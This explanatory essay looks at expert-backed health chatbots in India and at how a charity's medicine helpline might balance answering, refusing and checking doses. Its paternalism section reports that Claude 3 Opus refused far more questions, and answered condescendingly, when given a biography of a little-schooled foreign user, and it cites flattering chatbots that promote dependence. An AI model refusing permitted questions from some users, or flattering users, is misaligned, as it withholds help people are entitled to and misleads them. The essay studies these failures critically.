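Two Indian projects used health staff to back up a WhatsApp chatbot. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on CataractBot, which served cataract patients and their relatives at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It answered from documents that the hospital had approved, and marked each answer as unverified. A doctor then pressed yes to confirm the answer or no to reject it. If the doctor pressed no, the chatbot sent the patient a message to wait, the doctor typed a correction, and the chatbot sent a new answer. If the doctor did nothing for three hours, a second doctor received the question too. Coordinators checked answers about appointments and insurance in the same way.

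*ASHABot* describes a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan that passed only the questions it could not answer to nurse-midwives. At least three nurse-midwives had to agree before the health worker got a reply.

| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 318 patients and relatives | 20 health workers |
| Duration | 24 weeks | 107 days |
| Messages from users | 1,992 | 1,761 |
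| What experts saw | Nearly every answer | 264 questions the chatbot could not answer |
| What the user had meanwhile | An unverified answer, within about 9 seconds | "I don't know" |
| Average delay | 160 minutes for a check | 31 hours for one reply, 59 for an agreed answer |
| What experts left undone | 1% of medical answers, 25% of practical ones | 245 of the 264 questions got no agreed answer |

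CataractBot's doctors and coordinators did most of what the hospital asked of them. They rated about 85% of medical answers accurate and complete. As their corrections went into the chatbot's documents, the share of all answers they approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. The doctors also contradicted one another. One approved advice to wait ten days before washing hair, another changed it to two weeks, and the chatbot then gave both answers.

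The nurse-midwives had less reason to take part. They received 6,915 requests for help, accepted 1,491 and sent 788 messages. Nobody paid them for the work, some thought the questions too basic, and some feared looking ignorant. By the time a consensus answer arrived, the health workers had usually found one elsewhere. The arrangement also could not catch answers that the chatbot gave confidently but got wrong, because the nurse-midwives never saw the questions it had answered.

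Neither design suits a mother who needs advice about a sick child at night. In Bangalore a patient could read a wrong answer almost three hours before a doctor corrected it. That delay is tolerable when surgery is days away, but the correction comes too late if a child has already swallowed the medicine. In Rajasthan the nurse-midwives sent nothing after five in the afternoon. The results also don't show how people with little schooling would cope with a mark that labels an answer as unverified. Only 28 of the 202 CataractBot users who reported their education had stopped at tenth grade or earlier, and users sent only 94 spoken messages.

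The charity could combine the two approaches by sending prewritten advice on danger signs immediately and holding back every dose until a pharmacist approves it. If the line recommends 400 new medicines a month and each check takes three minutes, that is about 40 minutes of work a day, but someone has to be available at all hours. The charity should also test whether the checks catch errors by occasionally adding a wrong dose to the queue, with the pharmacist's prior agreement and no real patient involved. The pilot study *CataractBot* (2024) found that doctors' approval was central to patients' trust, so a careless check would make patients more likely to believe a wrong answer.

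### Protection and paternalism

People who favour protective defaults argue that whoever understands a risk and can reduce it should do so, rather than leave it to someone who can't assess it. The charity can measure how often the line gets doses wrong, but the mother can't tell whether the dose she is given is right. Critics of mandated disclosure add that warnings mainly help the educated. Protection also need not single out the poor. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering chatbots affected a broad range of people and concluded that anyone can be susceptible, which supports fixing the product for everyone.

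The opposing view is that restriction is paternalistic and takes help from people who have few other places to ask. One health worker asked ASHABot about vaginal discharge because she could not raise it openly with a male doctor. Another had given two babies each other's vaccines in a crowded session and could ask the chatbot what to do without being scolded. If the chatbot had refused to answer, they might not have asked anyone else.

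Refusals can also reflect condescension toward the user. In the MIT experiments, Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when given a biography of a foreign user with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It told one invented user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered such questions for other users.

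Even a default that people can switch off restricts some users more than others. Someone who is good with phones can change the setting in a minute, but a mother who has never opened a settings menu is stuck with it. She should be able to change it by speaking.

Sehgal and colleagues point to India's history of coercive population control and treat a woman's informed refusal of contraception as a legitimate outcome. By the same reasoning, a health line should give an adult full answers about her own contraception and leave the decision to her. The argument is weaker when someone else bears the risk. If a mother asks how much medicine to give a three-year-old, the child would suffer from a mistake and has no say.

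Even then, refusal protects the child only if it leads to better advice. Suppose the line gets 85% of doses right, a pharmacist 95% and the local shopkeeper 60%. If the line refuses, and half the mothers reach the pharmacist while the rest ask the shopkeeper, about 22 doses in every 100 are wrong, compared with 15 if the line had answered. Refusing reduces wrong doses only if more than 71% of mothers reach the pharmacist.

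The charity should therefore restrict certain questions rather than certain kinds of people, and only where it has arranged better help that most mothers will reach. It should also ring some of the mothers it has turned away to ask what they did next. If most went to the shopkeeper, it should lift the restriction or pay for more of the pharmacist's time.

### When 40% of users think a nurse reads their messages

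Suppose the charity has launched its line as "Doctor Didi", with a warm female voice, and has already rewritten the opening message twice. It then asks 150 mothers who reads their messages, and 60 (40%) still say a nurse does. The message needed 143 correct answers to pass.

Staff ask the same mothers what they would do if the child got worse in the night. Of the 60, 24 would go to the clinic anyway and 36 would wait for the nurse to ring. Those 36 are 24% of all the mothers, and their belief could harm a child. If 200 users a year have a child with a danger sign, about 48 of them would wait. The clinicians have judged that the line's other safeguards can catch about 20 such cases.

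Rewriting the explanation a third time is unlikely to be enough, because the product contradicts it. ASHABot's name on WhatsApp described it as a female friend, and it spoke in a woman's voice. One health worker concluded that a woman was answering. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced the chatbot would read it. Both made these mistakes despite having been offered training in how to use the chatbot.

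The charity considers changing the name, logo and voice, hoping to halve the share of mothers who would wait. It also considers making the belief partly true. Four hours after any report of a sick child, the line would ask how the child is breathing and alert an on-call nurse if the reply included a danger sign. Suppose the nurse reaches 140 of the 200 mothers in time. The estimates below are invented, and the charity would have to replace them with trial results.

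| Option | Mothers who would still wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the line as it is | 48 | None to the charity |
| New name, logo and voice | 24 | New recordings and posters |
| Nurse on call | 14 | A nurse on duty every night |
| Both changes | 7 | Recordings, posters and the nurse |
| No advice about sick children | Unknown | Every mother loses the advice |

The new name alone leaves the charity above its limit of 20. The nurse alone would bring it below the limit, but her calls might convince more mothers that she reads everything. If more than 20 of the 60 mothers out of her reach then waited, the charity would exceed the limit again. It should therefore make both changes and keep each alert open until the nurse closes it, even if the mother writes that the child seems better.

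The charity can change the name and logo within days, but hiring a nurse takes longer. Until the nurse starts, the line should give no advice at night that implies a sick child can stay at home. It should play the danger signs and tell mothers how to reach the clinic, though it can still give advice on fluids. Some mothers will make a needless journey, so the charity should hire quickly. If it can't raise the money for a nurse, the night restriction should stay until a new test shows that few enough mothers would wait.

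Once the nurse is on call, "No nurse hears your message" is no longer quite true. The recording could become "A computer answers you. A nurse may ring if it finds a danger sign, but never wait for her." That is harder to understand than the old sentence, so the charity has to test it on another 150 mothers. This time it should judge the result by what the mothers say they would do if the child got worse, not by who they think is reading.
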